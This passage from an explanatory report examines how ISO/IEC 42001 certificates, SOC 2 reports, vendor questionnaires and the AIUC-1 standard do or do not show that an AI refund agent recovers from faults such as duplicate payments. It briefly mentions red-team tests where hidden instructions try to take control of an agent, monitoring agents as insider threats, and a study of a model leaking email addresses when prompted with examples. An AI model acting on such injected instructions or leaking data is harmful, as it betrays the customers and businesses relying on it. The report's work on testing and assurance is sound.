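- Threshold: no more than 1 per cent.
- Response time: someone identifies every duplicate by the end of the next working day.

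The threshold determines how much testing the vendor has to do. Suppose it runs 200 tests and finds no duplicates. The true rate could still be above zero, because a rare fault may not show up in 200 attempts. The highest rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is the value of *p* for which 200 clean results in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.015

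That is 1.5 per cent, which is above the retailer's limit even though every test passed. With 300 clean tests, the figure falls to just under 1 per cent. Meeting a limit of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean tests. The calculation assumes the tests are independent, so running the same refund 300 times wouldn't count.

NIST's text supports this kind of arithmetic, since it recommends that organisations report measures of uncertainty with their test results. But the framework doesn't require it, and a vendor that chooses easier faults and a looser limit can equally claim to align with the framework.

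## What ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and SOC 2 reports show

To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report, a vendor has to open its records to an auditor, whereas it can claim to follow the NIST framework without any outside check. The best SOC 2 reports reach evidence grade 2, because the auditor has seen proof that the vendor rehearsed its recovery plan. However, the rehearsal usually covers servers and data, and neither audit requires anyone to test what happens to a customer's money when the refund agent loses a reply.

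### How an ISO/IEC 42001 audit works

The vendor first sets the scope, which is the part of its business the certificate will cover. A company with five AI products could certify four and leave out the refund agent. The vendor then assesses its risks and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls in the standard's Annex A that the vendor applies and those it leaves out. Elevate Consult, a consultancy, counts 38 Annex A controls under nine objectives.

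The certification body LRQA describes the audit's two stages for its clients in *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*. In stage 1, which usually takes two days, auditors read the scope, risk assessment, statement of applicability and internal audit records, and plan the next visit. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to check whether the vendor follows its own procedures. They also test a sample of the controls that affect the quality of the product. These control tests are the closest the audit comes to testing the agent itself, and LRQA doesn't list fault injection among them.

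Auditors grade the problems they find as major or minor nonconformities. A major one, such as a missing part of the management system, delays the certificate until the vendor fixes it. The vendor only has to propose a correction for a minor one, so a newly certified vendor may still have known weaknesses.

The certificate lasts three years. LRQA normally returns every six months and may review incidents, customer complaints and changes to the system. The Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* describes shorter yearly audits that focus on clauses 8 to 10 and sample the Annex A controls. An auditor might therefore not look at a particular control again until the certificate is due for renewal, by which time the vendor may have replaced the underlying model several times. LRQA warns clients that auditors who work from samples can miss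 problems.

### The rules for certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for certifiers. The final draft (ISO, 2025) bars them from advising a client on AI management or carrying out the client's internal audits, because they would then be auditing their own work. The audit team must understand both the technology and its use, such as fraud detection, but no single member needs to know all of this.

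The draft bases the length of an audit on the number of people who work on the client's AI systems, with adjustments. A 12-person vendor could get a short audit even if its agent pays out millions of dollars a year, unless the adjustments lengthen it. Certifiers must also show that they have appropriate liability cover, through insurance or another mechanism. The cover is for damage from the client's failure to meet its organisational duties under the standard. ISO notes that this is not product liability, so a retailer shouldn't expect the cover to pay for duplicate refunds.

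Accreditation bodies can use these rules to check certifiers. A certifier can also issue certificates without accreditation, and the Cloud Security Alliance says many people confuse the two. A buyer should look for the accreditation body's name on the certificate.

### What the standard requires on recovery

The table paraphrases the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 42001. Its grades are provisional because they depend on wording that a buyer can confirm only in the edition ISO sells.

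| Clause or control | What the vendor must have | What an auditor would look for | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Documented ways of testing the system, with criteria for using them | Test plans and results | 0 |
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Arrangements for monitoring, repairs, updates and support | Monitoring records and repair tickets | 1 |
| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Logs, at least while the system is in use | Entries from the live system | 1 |
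| A.8.4 Communication of incidents | A plan for telling users about incidents | The plan, and any messages sent | 1 |
| A.10.3 Suppliers | A process for keeping suppliers' products in line with the vendor's approach to responsible AI | Supplier reviews and contracts | 0 |
| Clause 10.2 Corrective action | A response whenever the vendor breaks one of its requirements: correct the problem, deal with the consequences and check that the fix worked | The record of each case | 2 |

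Validation gets a 0 because the vendor chooses what to validate. The vendor could satisfy the control by testing only how accurately the agent applies the refund rules. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) makes a similar criticism of ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act. It argues that both rely on evaluators being able to turn words like "accuracy" into something measurable, but offer little guidance on how.

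Clause 10.2 is the most useful for the repair step, since dealing with the consequences of a duplicate refund would include recovering the money and correcting the order. But the clause applies only if the duplicate breaks a requirement. A vendor whose specification limits each refund to $200 and has no rule about duplicates could treat two $120 payments as normal operation.

### What a SOC 2 auditor examines

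A SOC 2 report contains more detail than a certificate. In a Type 2 report, the auditor describes each test of the vendor's controls and its result. A Type 1 report has no such tests. A SOC 3 report is a shorter version that gives the auditor's opinion but doesn't describe the tests. So only a Type 2 report can show a buyer that someone exercised a recovery plan.

Every SOC 2 report covers security. The vendor decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The table uses the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). Auditors still apply these criteria, with explanatory notes the AICPA revised in 2022.

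| Criterion | Where it applies | What the vendor does | Grade in a Type 2 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC7.4 | Every report | Follows a set programme to understand, contain, remedy and communicate security incidents | 2 if there were incidents, otherwise 1 |
| CC7.5 | Every report | Develops and carries out activities to recover from security incidents | 2 if there were incidents or drills, otherwise 1 |
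| A1.2 | Availability | Maintains and monitors backups and recovery infrastructure | 1 |
| A1.3 | Availability | Tests its recovery plan procedures | 2 |
| PI1.1 to PI1.5 | Processing integrity | Has procedures for complete and accurate inputs, processing, outputs and storage | 1, or 2 if the auditor tested how the vendor corrects errors |

In a Type 1 report, all of these fall to grade 1, because the auditor checks only the design of the controls. None reaches grade 3, because the AICPA doesn't specify a fault, a performance measure or the buyer's configuration.

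CC7.4 and CC7.5 apply to "identified security incidents", which creates the same difficulty as NIST's incident definitions. Under CC7.2, the vendor monitors for anomalies, including errors, and decides whether they are security events. Staff would probably decide that a duplicate refund from an agent with valid credentials is not a security event. An auditor could read the criteria more broadly, since the AICPA includes "incorrect processing" among the things security controls prevent or detect.

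The AICPA also attaches "points of focus" to each criterion, which describe what good controls often include. One point of focus under CC7.5 is regular testing of the recovery plan, with scenarios in which key staff are unavailable. Auditors don't have to assess every point of focus, but testing is the criterion itself in A1.3, which is one of the availability criteria. A buyer who wants proof of a recovery test should therefore ask for a report that includes availability.

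Processing integrity is the SOC 2 category closest to the refund problem. It concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, and one point of focus is that the vendor detects and corrects errors promptly. Availability doesn't cover this, since the AICPA defines it as whether people can access the system. The AICPA also sets no minimum level of performance for availability.

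All of these criteria depend on the vendor's "objectives", which in a SOC 2 audit come from its commitments to customers and its system requirements, so buyers have some influence over them. If the vendor's standard contract promises that no refund will be issued twice, that promise becomes a commitment its controls have to support. A promise made to only one retailer may not appear in a report written for all customers.

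### How a vendor can pass a real recovery test

Suppose the refund agent's vendor includes availability in its SOC 2 report and tests its recovery plan twice a year. In May, engineers switch off the main server at 09:00, start a replacement in another region, load the latest backup and check that no records are missing. Service returns at 10:20, within the four-hour target. In October, they repeat the test with the lead engineer absent. The auditor reads the records of both tests and reports no exceptions under A1.3.

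The tests are good evidence that the vendor can restore its servers. But the engineers disconnected the payment company before each test to avoid paying anyone by accident, so no refund was in progress when the server stopped, and nobody had to work out afterwards who had been paid.

The live agent retries whenever it doesn't receive a reply. At the earlier example's rate of 60 duplicate $120 refunds a month, it issues 720 duplicates in a year, and the retailer overpays by $86,400. The servers stay up and nobody identifies a security incident, so the auditor's opinion remains correct.

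Adding processing integrity would help only if the vendor had the right control. Software that checks each refund against the $200 limit would pass every duplicate. A nightly comparison of the payment company's records with the order database would expose the first duplicates within a day, and the auditor could check that staff had done the comparison.

### Carve-outs and duties passed to the customer

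The vendor also has to decide how its report treats suppliers, such as the company that provides its model. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also examines the supplier's controls, which requires the supplier's cooperation. Under the carve-out method, the vendor names the service it relies on and the controls it expects the supplier to have, but the auditor doesn't test those controls. METR, for example, carved out Amazon's cloud services. A small vendor would probably have to carve out a large model provider, which has little reason to open its records to each customer's auditor.

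CC9.2 requires the vendor to assess and manage the risks from its suppliers, including any it carves out, and it might do so by reading the model provider's own SOC 2 report once a year. The retailer can also ask for that report, but should check which categories it covers. State of AI, an anonymous reference site, lists OpenAI's report for January to June 2025 as covering every category except processing integrity. If that is right, and the vendor's report omits that category too, neither auditor has given an opinion on whether the processing was complete and accurate.

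Vendors pass some duties to their customers as well. A SOC 2 report may list "complementary user entity controls", which are things the customer must do for the vendor's controls to work. For the refund agent, the list might include:

- reviewing the agent's permissions every quarter;
- comparing the payment company's records with the order database;
- reporting incorrect refunds to the vendor.

Vendors have good reason to do this, because only the retailer may have access to its account with the payment company. But a retailer that files the report without reading the list might assume that the vendor makes the comparison, while the vendor's auditor assumes that the retailer does. Both companies could then pass their audits even though nobody looks for duplicates.

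### What the AICPA has published about AI

Bacudo (2026) explains in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* that the AICPA's October 2026 practice aid on AI is for accountants who audit financial statements. It doesn't cover SOC 2, but it could still affect the retailer, whose own auditor might ask how the agent's refunds reach the accounts.

Later that month the AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria, with comments open until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). A separate proposal would change how vendors describe their systems (O'Bannon, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). If the AICPA adopts the new criteria, they will apply to audits that begin on or after 31 December 2027. Most reports that buyers read before then will still use the 2017 criteria.

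Fitzgerald (2026) describes the draft criteria in detail in *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, written for Secureframe, a company that sells compliance software. The number of criteria would fall from 61 to 50. The availability category would gain a criterion, A1.4, on testing resilience and recovery. But planning for business disruption, now part of every report under CC9.1, would move into the availability category, which is optional, so a buyer with a security-only report could learn less about recovery than before.

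The draft adds AI to the points of focus rather than creating separate AI criteria. Topics include model monitoring, prompt manipulation, automated decisions and assessing outside models as suppliers. Monitoring could help staff notice a failure, but none of the listed topics is about repairing wrong actions. The AICPA is still working on guidance for applying the criteria to AI. It and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company have also announced a joint certification that covers AI agents, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*.

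### Should auditors certify the organisation or the agent?

The best argument for these audits is that they provide evidence a buyer can't easily collect. A retailer with 30 suppliers can't spend a year watching each one, but an independent auditor can. Because auditors assess all the vendors against the same criteria, the retailer can also compare their reports.

A Type 2 report is particularly good at showing whether staff keep up a routine. Suppose the vendor says it compares payment records every night, but skips one night in ten. An auditor who checks 25 randomly chosen nights has a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one gap:

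1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93

A demonstration on the day of the sale would not show this. The audits also have an advantage over a single test of the agent, which may be out of date as soon as the vendor changes the model. If the vendor reliably tests every change, its customers have some protection when the model changes again.

This argument assumes that the auditor works carefully. Journal of Accountancy (2026) describes technology companies that promise "fast and easy" SOC reports, and in February 2026 the journal published an article on the threat to the reports' credibility. The AICPA is responding by tightening peer review, in which accounting firms check one another's work. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that, from June 2026, AICPA staff planned to identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 audits and brief the reviewers early.

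Critics argue that even a careful audit of the vendor examines the wrong thing. Hsu and colleagues propose a deployment-based approach in which a new model, an extra tool or wider permissions can void the agent's reliability profile, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would normally remain valid after the same change.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the audit company Eticas, show how much a test can add to a written control. They use published results from tests of whether an old model, GPT-4-0314, would reveal email addresses that had appeared earlier in its input. It revealed none when the testers simply asked. When shown one example of a model revealing an address, it did so in 51 per cent of trials, and when shown three, in 84 per cent. A written policy against leaking personal data would not show these differences.

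The critics are right about the limits of these audits. ISO's own rules treat product certification as a separate scheme, under ISO/IEC 17065, to which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can contribute (ISO, 2025). Buyers still have reason to consider the audits, because a vendor could make fault testing one of its controls. For example, it could run 300 refunds with lost replies after every model change and block the release if any customer is refunded twice. A SOC 2 auditor could then confirm that the vendor ran the test each time. The retailer would still need to repeat the test itself, because the results would come from the vendor's test configuration.

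### Which pages to read

LRQA keeps its findings confidential, so a buyer has to ask the vendor for the ISO audit report. Vendors usually share SOC 2 reports under a confidentiality agreement. For recovery, a buyer can skip most of both documents and read these parts:

| Document | Part | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Scope and accreditation | Does the scope include the agent, and who accredited the certifier? |
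| Statement of applicability | The five controls in the table above | Which has the vendor left out, and why? Is this the version the auditor reviewed? |
| ISO audit report | Findings | Are there open problems with monitoring, incidents or suppliers? |
| SOC 2 report | Auditor's opinion | Is it Type 2? Which categories and dates does it cover, and did the auditor have reservations? |
| SOC 2 report | System description | Is the agent included? Which suppliers has the vendor carved out, and what incidents does it disclose? |
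| SOC 2 report | Customer controls | Who compares payments with orders? |
| SOC 2 report | Tests of CC7.4, CC7.5, A1.3 and any processing-integrity controls | What did staff actually rehearse or correct, and what exceptions did the auditor find? |

If the auditor writes that no incidents occurred, the buyer should ask how the vendor's staff would have noticed one. The vendor with 720 duplicate refunds could truthfully have told its auditor that it knew of no incidents.

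The buyer should also check when the report's period ended. Vendors often cover the months since then with a "bridge letter", a self-report stating that nothing important has changed. If the product is an agent, the buyer should ask whether the vendor counts a new model version as an important change.

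## What procurement questionnaires ask and what vendors answer

If a vendor's audit report doesn't mention duplicate refunds, the retailer can ask about them directly. Several organizations publish standard questionnaires for AI vendors that include questions about recovery. Most of these questions let the vendor describe a plan without proving that anyone has used it, and most are about outages rather than an agent that has done something wrong. The best evidence on how vendors answer comes from 39 forms they completed for American local governments. In more than half, the vendor gave no performance results, although the form asked for them.

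### Yes-or-no answers in the AI-CAIQ

The Cloud Security Alliance released version 1.1 of its AI-CAIQ questionnaire in June 2026. It has 320 questions on 247 controls, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework*. The controls come from the alliance's AI Controls Matrix, whose 18 domains include business continuity, change management and incident handling.

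Buyers can send the questions to a vendor or look for its answers on the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry. *Critical AI SaaS on Google Cloud* (2026), a registry page for an Australian product, describes an earlier version of the questionnaire as "a set of Yes/No questions" and labels the answers a self-assessment. The package for the alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) includes rules for documenting the evidence for each answer, and a buyer could insist that vendors follow them.

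Each question maps to a control, so a vendor that answers yes is claiming, at most, to meet that control as worded. The wording below comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026). The last two columns give the evidence grade when the buyer accepts a yes alone and when the buyer also demands a record.

| Control | Wording | Bare yes | Yes with a record |
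|---|---|---|---|
| BCR-06 Continuity exercises | "Exercise and test business continuity and operational resilience plans at least annually" | 1 | 2 |
| BCR-08 Backup | "verify restoration from backup for resiliency" | 1 | 2 |
| BCR-10 Disaster exercises | "Exercise the disaster response plan annually or upon significant changes" | 1 | 2 |
| CCC-07 Detecting changes | "Implement detection measures with proactive notification" | 1 | 2 |
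| AIS-11 Agent boundaries | "Establish security boundaries for agents" | 0 | 0 |

The continuity control requires a yearly exercise, but it becomes a grade 1 question if the buyer lets vendors leave the evidence section blank.

Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, which lists the control titles from an earlier version, includes others relevant to recovery: Incident Response Testing, Incident Response Metrics, Change Restoration, Model Failure and Transaction/Activity Logging. The titles don't show how much proof each control requires, but a retailer without time for 320 questions could start with these. It should match answers by title rather than number, because version 1.1 renumbered some controls. For example, AIS-08 used to cover input validation and now covers API security.

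### Drills for a service that has stopped

Auditors who follow the alliance's guidelines check that continuity drills cover both outages and degraded performance of the AI service. They also check that staff tried manual workarounds and showed, in role-play or a simulation, that they knew the procedures. These checks are a good test of whether staff can fall back to manual work, but not of whether they can recover duplicate refunds.

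One unusual step in the backup guidelines is for auditors to assess whether backups keep the AI system and the company's own business systems consistent, particularly where data flows in both directions. This is close to reconciliation, and it would detect a refund that appears in the agent's log but not in the order database. It wouldn't necessarily detect the 30 refunds lost in the earlier server crash, because the payment company held the surviving record of those.

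The guidelines come closest to grade 3 in two change-management controls. Under CCC-06, the buyer records a baseline that includes the model version, prompts, permissions, data connectors and safety settings, which together nearly define a deployment. Under CCC-07, auditors check that monitoring catches departures from the baseline. They sample features, simulate poor responses, enter prompts known to produce false statements, and check that alerts arrive quickly enough to limit the number of users affected.

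This is fault injection on the buyer's own configuration to check whether a failure is noticed. It falls short of grade 3 because the alliance doesn't give a number for "quickly enough". The suggested faults also lie in what the AI writes or how users react to it, so an auditor could work through the whole list without ever blocking a payment company's reply.

These steps are for an audit of the buyer. The refund agent's vendor is an application provider, which the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) defines as a party that builds AI applications and is responsible for the controls inside them. A vendor that answers yes to the question on continuity exercises is therefore describing its own drills, and only the retailer can find out whether the retailer's staff could process refunds by hand.

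To assess a buyer against AIS-11, the five-word control on agent boundaries, auditors check that the buyer has a policy on agents, trains its staff, approves each tool after a risk assessment, monitors use and gets documentation from the vendor. The monitoring covers "inappropriate actions, or unexpected behaviors", so it might help someone notice duplicate refunds, but none of the steps covers cancelling or correcting them.

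### What the health sector's questions ask for

The Health Sector Coordinating Council publishes the full text of its questions, so a buyer can see what a vendor has to supply. Its list of AI-specific questions has 69 entries, each with two or more prompts, and six of the entries concern recovery.

| Question | What the vendor describes | Does it concern an agent's actions? |
|---|---|---|
| "What happens when AI systems fail or produce erroneous outputs?" | Fail-safe mechanisms, warnings to users, fallbacks | Only its outputs |
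| "How are model versions controlled, and how are rollback procedures defined?" | Version control, rollback and its testing | No |
| "What channels exist for contesting or appealing decisions made by AI systems?" | Human review, and how staff correct errors | Yes, once someone complains |
| "What reporting mechanisms exist for AI incidents or failures?" | Internal tracking, reports to regulators and customers | Possibly |
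| "What SLAs do you offer for system uptime and support?" | Uptime guarantee, support times, continuity plans | No |
| "What contingency plans exist for AI service disruptions?" | Fallbacks and alternatives if an outside AI service fails | No |

A bare yes won't answer any of these, which is an improvement on the AI-CAIQ. But all six are grade 1, because they use the verbs "describe", "explain", "detail" or "specify", and a vendor can satisfy them with a well-written paragraph. The council does require proof in its general security questions, where the vendor must supply its most recent penetration test summary. That summary reports what happened when testers tried to break in. The guide has no equivalent request for the latest recovery test.

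Of the six questions, only the one about appeals covers the repair step, which is what happens after someone identifies an error. An appeals process would help a customer whose valid claim the agent rejected, but it would help less with duplicate refunds, because a customer who receives $240 instead of $120 has little reason to appeal.

In the guide, "rollback" means returning to an earlier version of the model. This can stop an agent from repeating a mistake caused by a faulty update, but it doesn't correct payments already made.

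The guide's advice on agents helps explain the gap: in health care, "AI should recommend, not execute, medication changes or order modifications". In a hospital that follows this advice, a doctor makes the change, and the hospital already has ways to correct doctors' orders. A refund agent, by contrast, is meant to issue refunds itself.

When a vendor's product includes agents, the council recommends treating each agent as a potential insider threat. The hospital would give it a unique identity, manage its credentials like those of a privileged account, record its normal behaviour and watch for deviations. This could catch an agent that starts reading files it has never needed, but it is less likely to catch duplicate refunds, because they involve only the agent's usual tools.

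### The tests that come after the contract

The health guide's best recovery checks come after the questionnaire, when the hospital installs the product in a test environment connected to copies of its own systems. Staff then validate the rollback and recovery procedures, test how the system fails, confirm that people can override it, and verify that it handles "missing or incomplete data" properly. Mishandling incomplete data led the refund agent to pay a customer based on only 20 of 46 orders.

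These tests use the buyer's configuration, and some specify a fault. They lack only a required measurement, so they rank at the top of grade 2. They happen after the hospital has chosen the vendor and negotiated the contract, when a bad result is hard to act on. The council's sample contract makes live use conditional on a successful pilot, but the vendor gives the required written approval. A buyer would do better with a clause that lets it withdraw without penalty if the system fails the recovery tests.

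The council also wants hospitals to prepare a graduated incident response before launch. Staff first slow the system down, then restrict its inputs and outputs, then remove some of its capabilities, and finally shut it off, with a plan for continuing care at each stage. For the refund agent, removing a capability might mean withdrawing its permission to pay while it keeps answering questions about deliveries. This is a better containment plan than a single off switch, provided someone has checked that the permission can be withdrawn separately.

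### What the sample contract pays for

The council's sample contract guarantees 99.9 per cent uptime each month, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The vendor refunds 5 per cent of its fee for each 0.1 percentage point of shortfall, although the council leaves the 5 per cent figure open to negotiation.

Suppose the refund agent is down for 6 hours and 42 minutes, the length of OpenAI's outage in July 2026. Uptime for the month is 99.07 per cent, 0.83 points below the guarantee, and the retailer gets a credit of 40 per cent. In another month, the agent stays up but pays 60 customers twice, at a cost of $7,200, and the retailer gets nothing under the uptime clause. The sample contract also guarantees accuracy, but that might not help either, because the agent decided each refund correctly.

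The incident clause is broader. The vendor must report security incidents, model failures, "performance anomalies" and other events affecting the product, within two hours if they are critical and 24 hours if not. These deadlines still depend on someone noticing and classifying the event. The list of reportable events could well include duplicate refunds, which the NIST definitions of an incident probably don't cover. The vendor must also help with containment and repair at no extra charge.

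Before service resumes after a serious incident, the vendor supplies a report on the cause, the scope of the impact and the remedy. The report earns grade 2 because it records an actual recovery. The other documents the clause calls for concern security: evidence of patches, an updated security assessment, a certificate from the vendor's security chief and, after some breaches, an independent penetration test. A retailer could strengthen the clause by defining "scope of impact" as a list of every incorrect action and what the vendor did about it.

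The council recommends at least 12 to 18 months' notice before a product's end of life, and tells buyers to plan for the retirement of underlying models that the vendor doesn't control. It also recommends comparing the old system's outputs with the new one's before switching. That would show whether both agents approve the same claims, but the retailer would have to drop some replies on purpose to learn whether the new agent is as safe as the old one when a reply goes missing.

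The vendor must hand over the buyer's data before deleting its own copies. For the refund agent, this data should include the action ledger, because the old vendor's system may hold the only record of a refund that is still being processed on the last day of the contract.

### The SIG and Virginia's form

Many financial firms use the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire, or SIG, from Shared Assessments, a membership organisation for managing supplier risk. State of AI describes its AI section as covering transparency, fairness, accountability and regulatory compliance. The section first appeared in the 2024 edition, which drew on NIST's AI framework, and the 2026 edition adds controls from ISO/IEC 42001. Neither NIST's framework nor the ISO standard requires fault tests with measured results. Other parts of the SIG may well ask about recovery, but a buyer would need to check whether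 those questions cover an agent's actions or only service uptime.

Governments have also written their own forms. The *AI Vendor Assessment Plan*, from Virginia's data governance office (ODGA), is the second of three documents. In the first, an agency decides whether to use AI for the task at all and commits to testing, monitoring and oversight. The vendor form mainly covers transparency, bias testing, security and training data, and feeds into the contract. In the third document, written before the system goes live, the agency plans how to carry out its commitments.

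The vendor form's four stated subjects don't include recovery, which fits more naturally in the third document and in the later phases of the health guide. This division is reasonable because an agency can't plan a fallback in detail until it knows what it is buying. But it means two vendors can compete for a contract without the agency comparing how well their products recover.

### What 39 vendors wrote

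Unlike the AI-CAIQ, the AI FactSheet from the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, has 23 open-ended questions. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues studied 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from government.

The form covers the system's purpose, training data, performance, independent evaluations and governance. It also has a question about the conditions in which the system works badly, which is the closest it comes to covering failure, according to the study. That question is grade 0 on the recovery scale because a vendor can answer it without saying what anyone does about those conditions.

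Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 using a published rubric for transparency in public-sector AI. Vendors did best at explaining their product's purpose and limits, with 16 of the 39 getting full marks. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

Vendors' answers about performance were no better. Of the 39 vendors, 21 reported no results, although 18 of them named a metric, such as accuracy. Some of the others gave a number that a buyer couldn't interpret. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. If the product got nine of ten questions right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 98 per cent. If it got 900 of 1,000 right, the range would be 88 to 92 per cent. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, which would have let buyers compare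 products.

Other vendors measured something else. One reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which matters to a buyer but doesn't show whether the reports were correct. A refund agent's vendor could likewise report that customers now wait two minutes instead of two days, even in a month when the agent issued 60 duplicate refunds.

Asked about poor operating conditions, one vendor wrote that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". This gives a buyer nothing to act on, but it may have been sincere. The vendor also said that its customers' own staff train the model, so performance probably does vary between customers. A refund vendor could give the same answer about lost replies, and it would be partly true, because the number of duplicate refunds depends on whether the retailer's payment company honours idempotency keys.

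### Why the answers were thin

Kuehnert and colleagues attribute this mostly to the vendors' circumstances, and not to bad faith or the form's design.

The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, so vendors write for both potential customers and competitors. One person at a vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form, but worried that anything sent to a government could become public under freedom-of-information law and reach a rival. Another vendor would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Legal risk made vendors more cautious, especially small firms without lawyers or compliance staff.

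Some vendors didn't have the information. A company that builds on another firm's model usually can't see its training data, and several vendors said they were unable, rather than unwilling, to answer.

Buyers contributed too, as vendors and agencies both acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret a detailed answer. A finance specialist at one small city said, "We don't want to get technical about how [the AI] works." The coalition's own reviewers mainly check that a form is complete, not that it is accurate, so a vendor that spends a week measuring its error rate may get no more credit than one that writes a confident sentence. Agencies often rely on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates instead.

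These causes don't all apply equally to recovery. Dependence on an upstream model can justify a vendor's failure to describe the model's training data, but it is a poor reason for having no recovery results. The refund agent's vendor can block a reply and count the duplicate payments without knowing how the model works internally. Vendors would also have less reason to fear publicity when answering a private retailer, which can promise to keep the answers confidential.

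Vendors may instead have never measured their performance. The study can't distinguish vendors that withheld a figure from those that had none, because both leave the figure off the form. For recovery, it seems more likely that vendors have no figure, since few customers ask for one.

### Questionnaires as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues still think the FactSheet is worth having, mainly for the discussion it starts. It gives both sides shared terms, shows where an answer is weak and lets the buyer ask a better question next time. For example, one vendor wrote that it dealt with bias through "a mandatory human review process". An agency could then ask who the reviewers are, what they see and how often they overrule the system.

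Interviewees on both sides supported this view. A city privacy specialist described a vendor that answered more openly because it knew the form "wasn't a 'gotcha'". The answers were imperfect, but the city and the vendor then improved the system together. A vendor said that sharing more had brought it better opportunities with state and local governments.

This is a fair defence of the form, but there is less evidence for it than for the form's weaknesses. The researchers counted missing results across 39 documents, but they did not count how often a follow-up conversation filled the gap. Conversations also depend on expertise that many agencies lack. A buyer who doesn't know that a payment request can succeed while its reply is lost won't think to ask about it. Anything the vendor promises in conversation also needs to go into the contract, or it may be hard to enforce.

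The researchers advise the coalition not to base its planned quality certification solely on FactSheet answers, and suggest that governments combine the form with independent audits, pilots in a test environment and tests of the system itself. They also propose that governments share how products performed after purchase. This could be especially useful for assessing recovery, because a city that has dealt with a failure knows things that no vendor would put on a public form.

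The study did not examine recovery questions, so it supports only a limited inference about them. Its vendors seldom gave figures for how well their products normally worked, even when the form asked directly. A written question about recovery, such as what happens when a payment company's reply goes missing, would probably not produce a figure on its own either, because recovery is harder to measure and the results are less flattering to publish.

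Other vendors might do better. The FactSheet is voluntary, public and open-ended, and all nine vendor interviewees worked for organisations with 200 people or fewer. A large bank that sends a confidential questionnaire before a valuable contract has far more leverage. More specific questions may also help. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest studying New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which specifies the metric that a bias audit must report. A retailer could be equally specific and ask how many of 200 test refunds with lost replies led to a second payment. That question would be harder to answer with a claim of "high accuracy", though the vendor could still leave it blank.

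## Standards written for agents and who does the testing

A vendor can leave an awkward question on a form blank, but under AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, someone other than the vendor tests the agent every three months. These testers mostly attack the agent or try to provoke unsafe answers, and the standard doesn't require them to break one of the agent's tools or interrupt a payment. The Agent Reliability Profile, which Hsu and colleagues proposed, covers broken tools and recovery but is still a working draft.

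### How AIUC-1 certification works

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation*, which reproduces that month's release of AIUC-1, to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The release has 51 active requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Some are optional, including one on letting users pause or stop the agent.

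For certification, an outside auditor accredited by AIUC examines the vendor's controls, and AIUC tests the agent. AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. The audit is repeated every year and the tests every quarter. BSI, a British standards company, is one of the auditors. Its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes its part as assessing governance, policies, processes and operational controls. A well-known auditor's name on the paperwork therefore doesn't mean that the auditor ran the agent.

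### What the quarterly tests would miss

The standard calls for tests in six areas at least every three months. The last column applies each one to the refund agent.

| Test | What the tester looks for | Would it reveal a double refund after a lost reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness (B001) | Whether hidden instructions or other attacks can take control of the agent | No |
| Harmful outputs (C010) | Offensive, biased or deceptive answers, or high-risk advice | No |
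| Out-of-scope outputs (C011) | Answers on subjects the agent should avoid, such as politics | No |
| Customer-defined risk (C012) | Other high-risk outputs listed in the vendor's own risk taxonomy | Only if the vendor lists it |
| Hallucinations (D002) | Statements the model has made up | No |
| Tool calls (D004) | Unauthorised actions, access to restricted information, decisions outside the agent's scope | Probably not |

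The tool-call test comes closest to testing failure recovery. AIUC illustrates it with an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The vendor shows that it has approved each tool, set transaction limits and kept records, and the tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority.

The retailer's agent could pass this test. A tester asks it to refund $5,000, reveal another customer's address and raise its own limit, and it refuses each time. A week later the payment company's reply doesn't arrive, and the agent sends a second $120 refund. It used an approved tool, stayed under its $200 limit and paid a customer who was owed a refund, none of which the test was designed to catch.

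According to an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, the standard's reliability section covers hallucinations and unauthorised tool calls. The Princeton team used a broader meaning of "reliability" and also tested whether agents kept working when tools broke.

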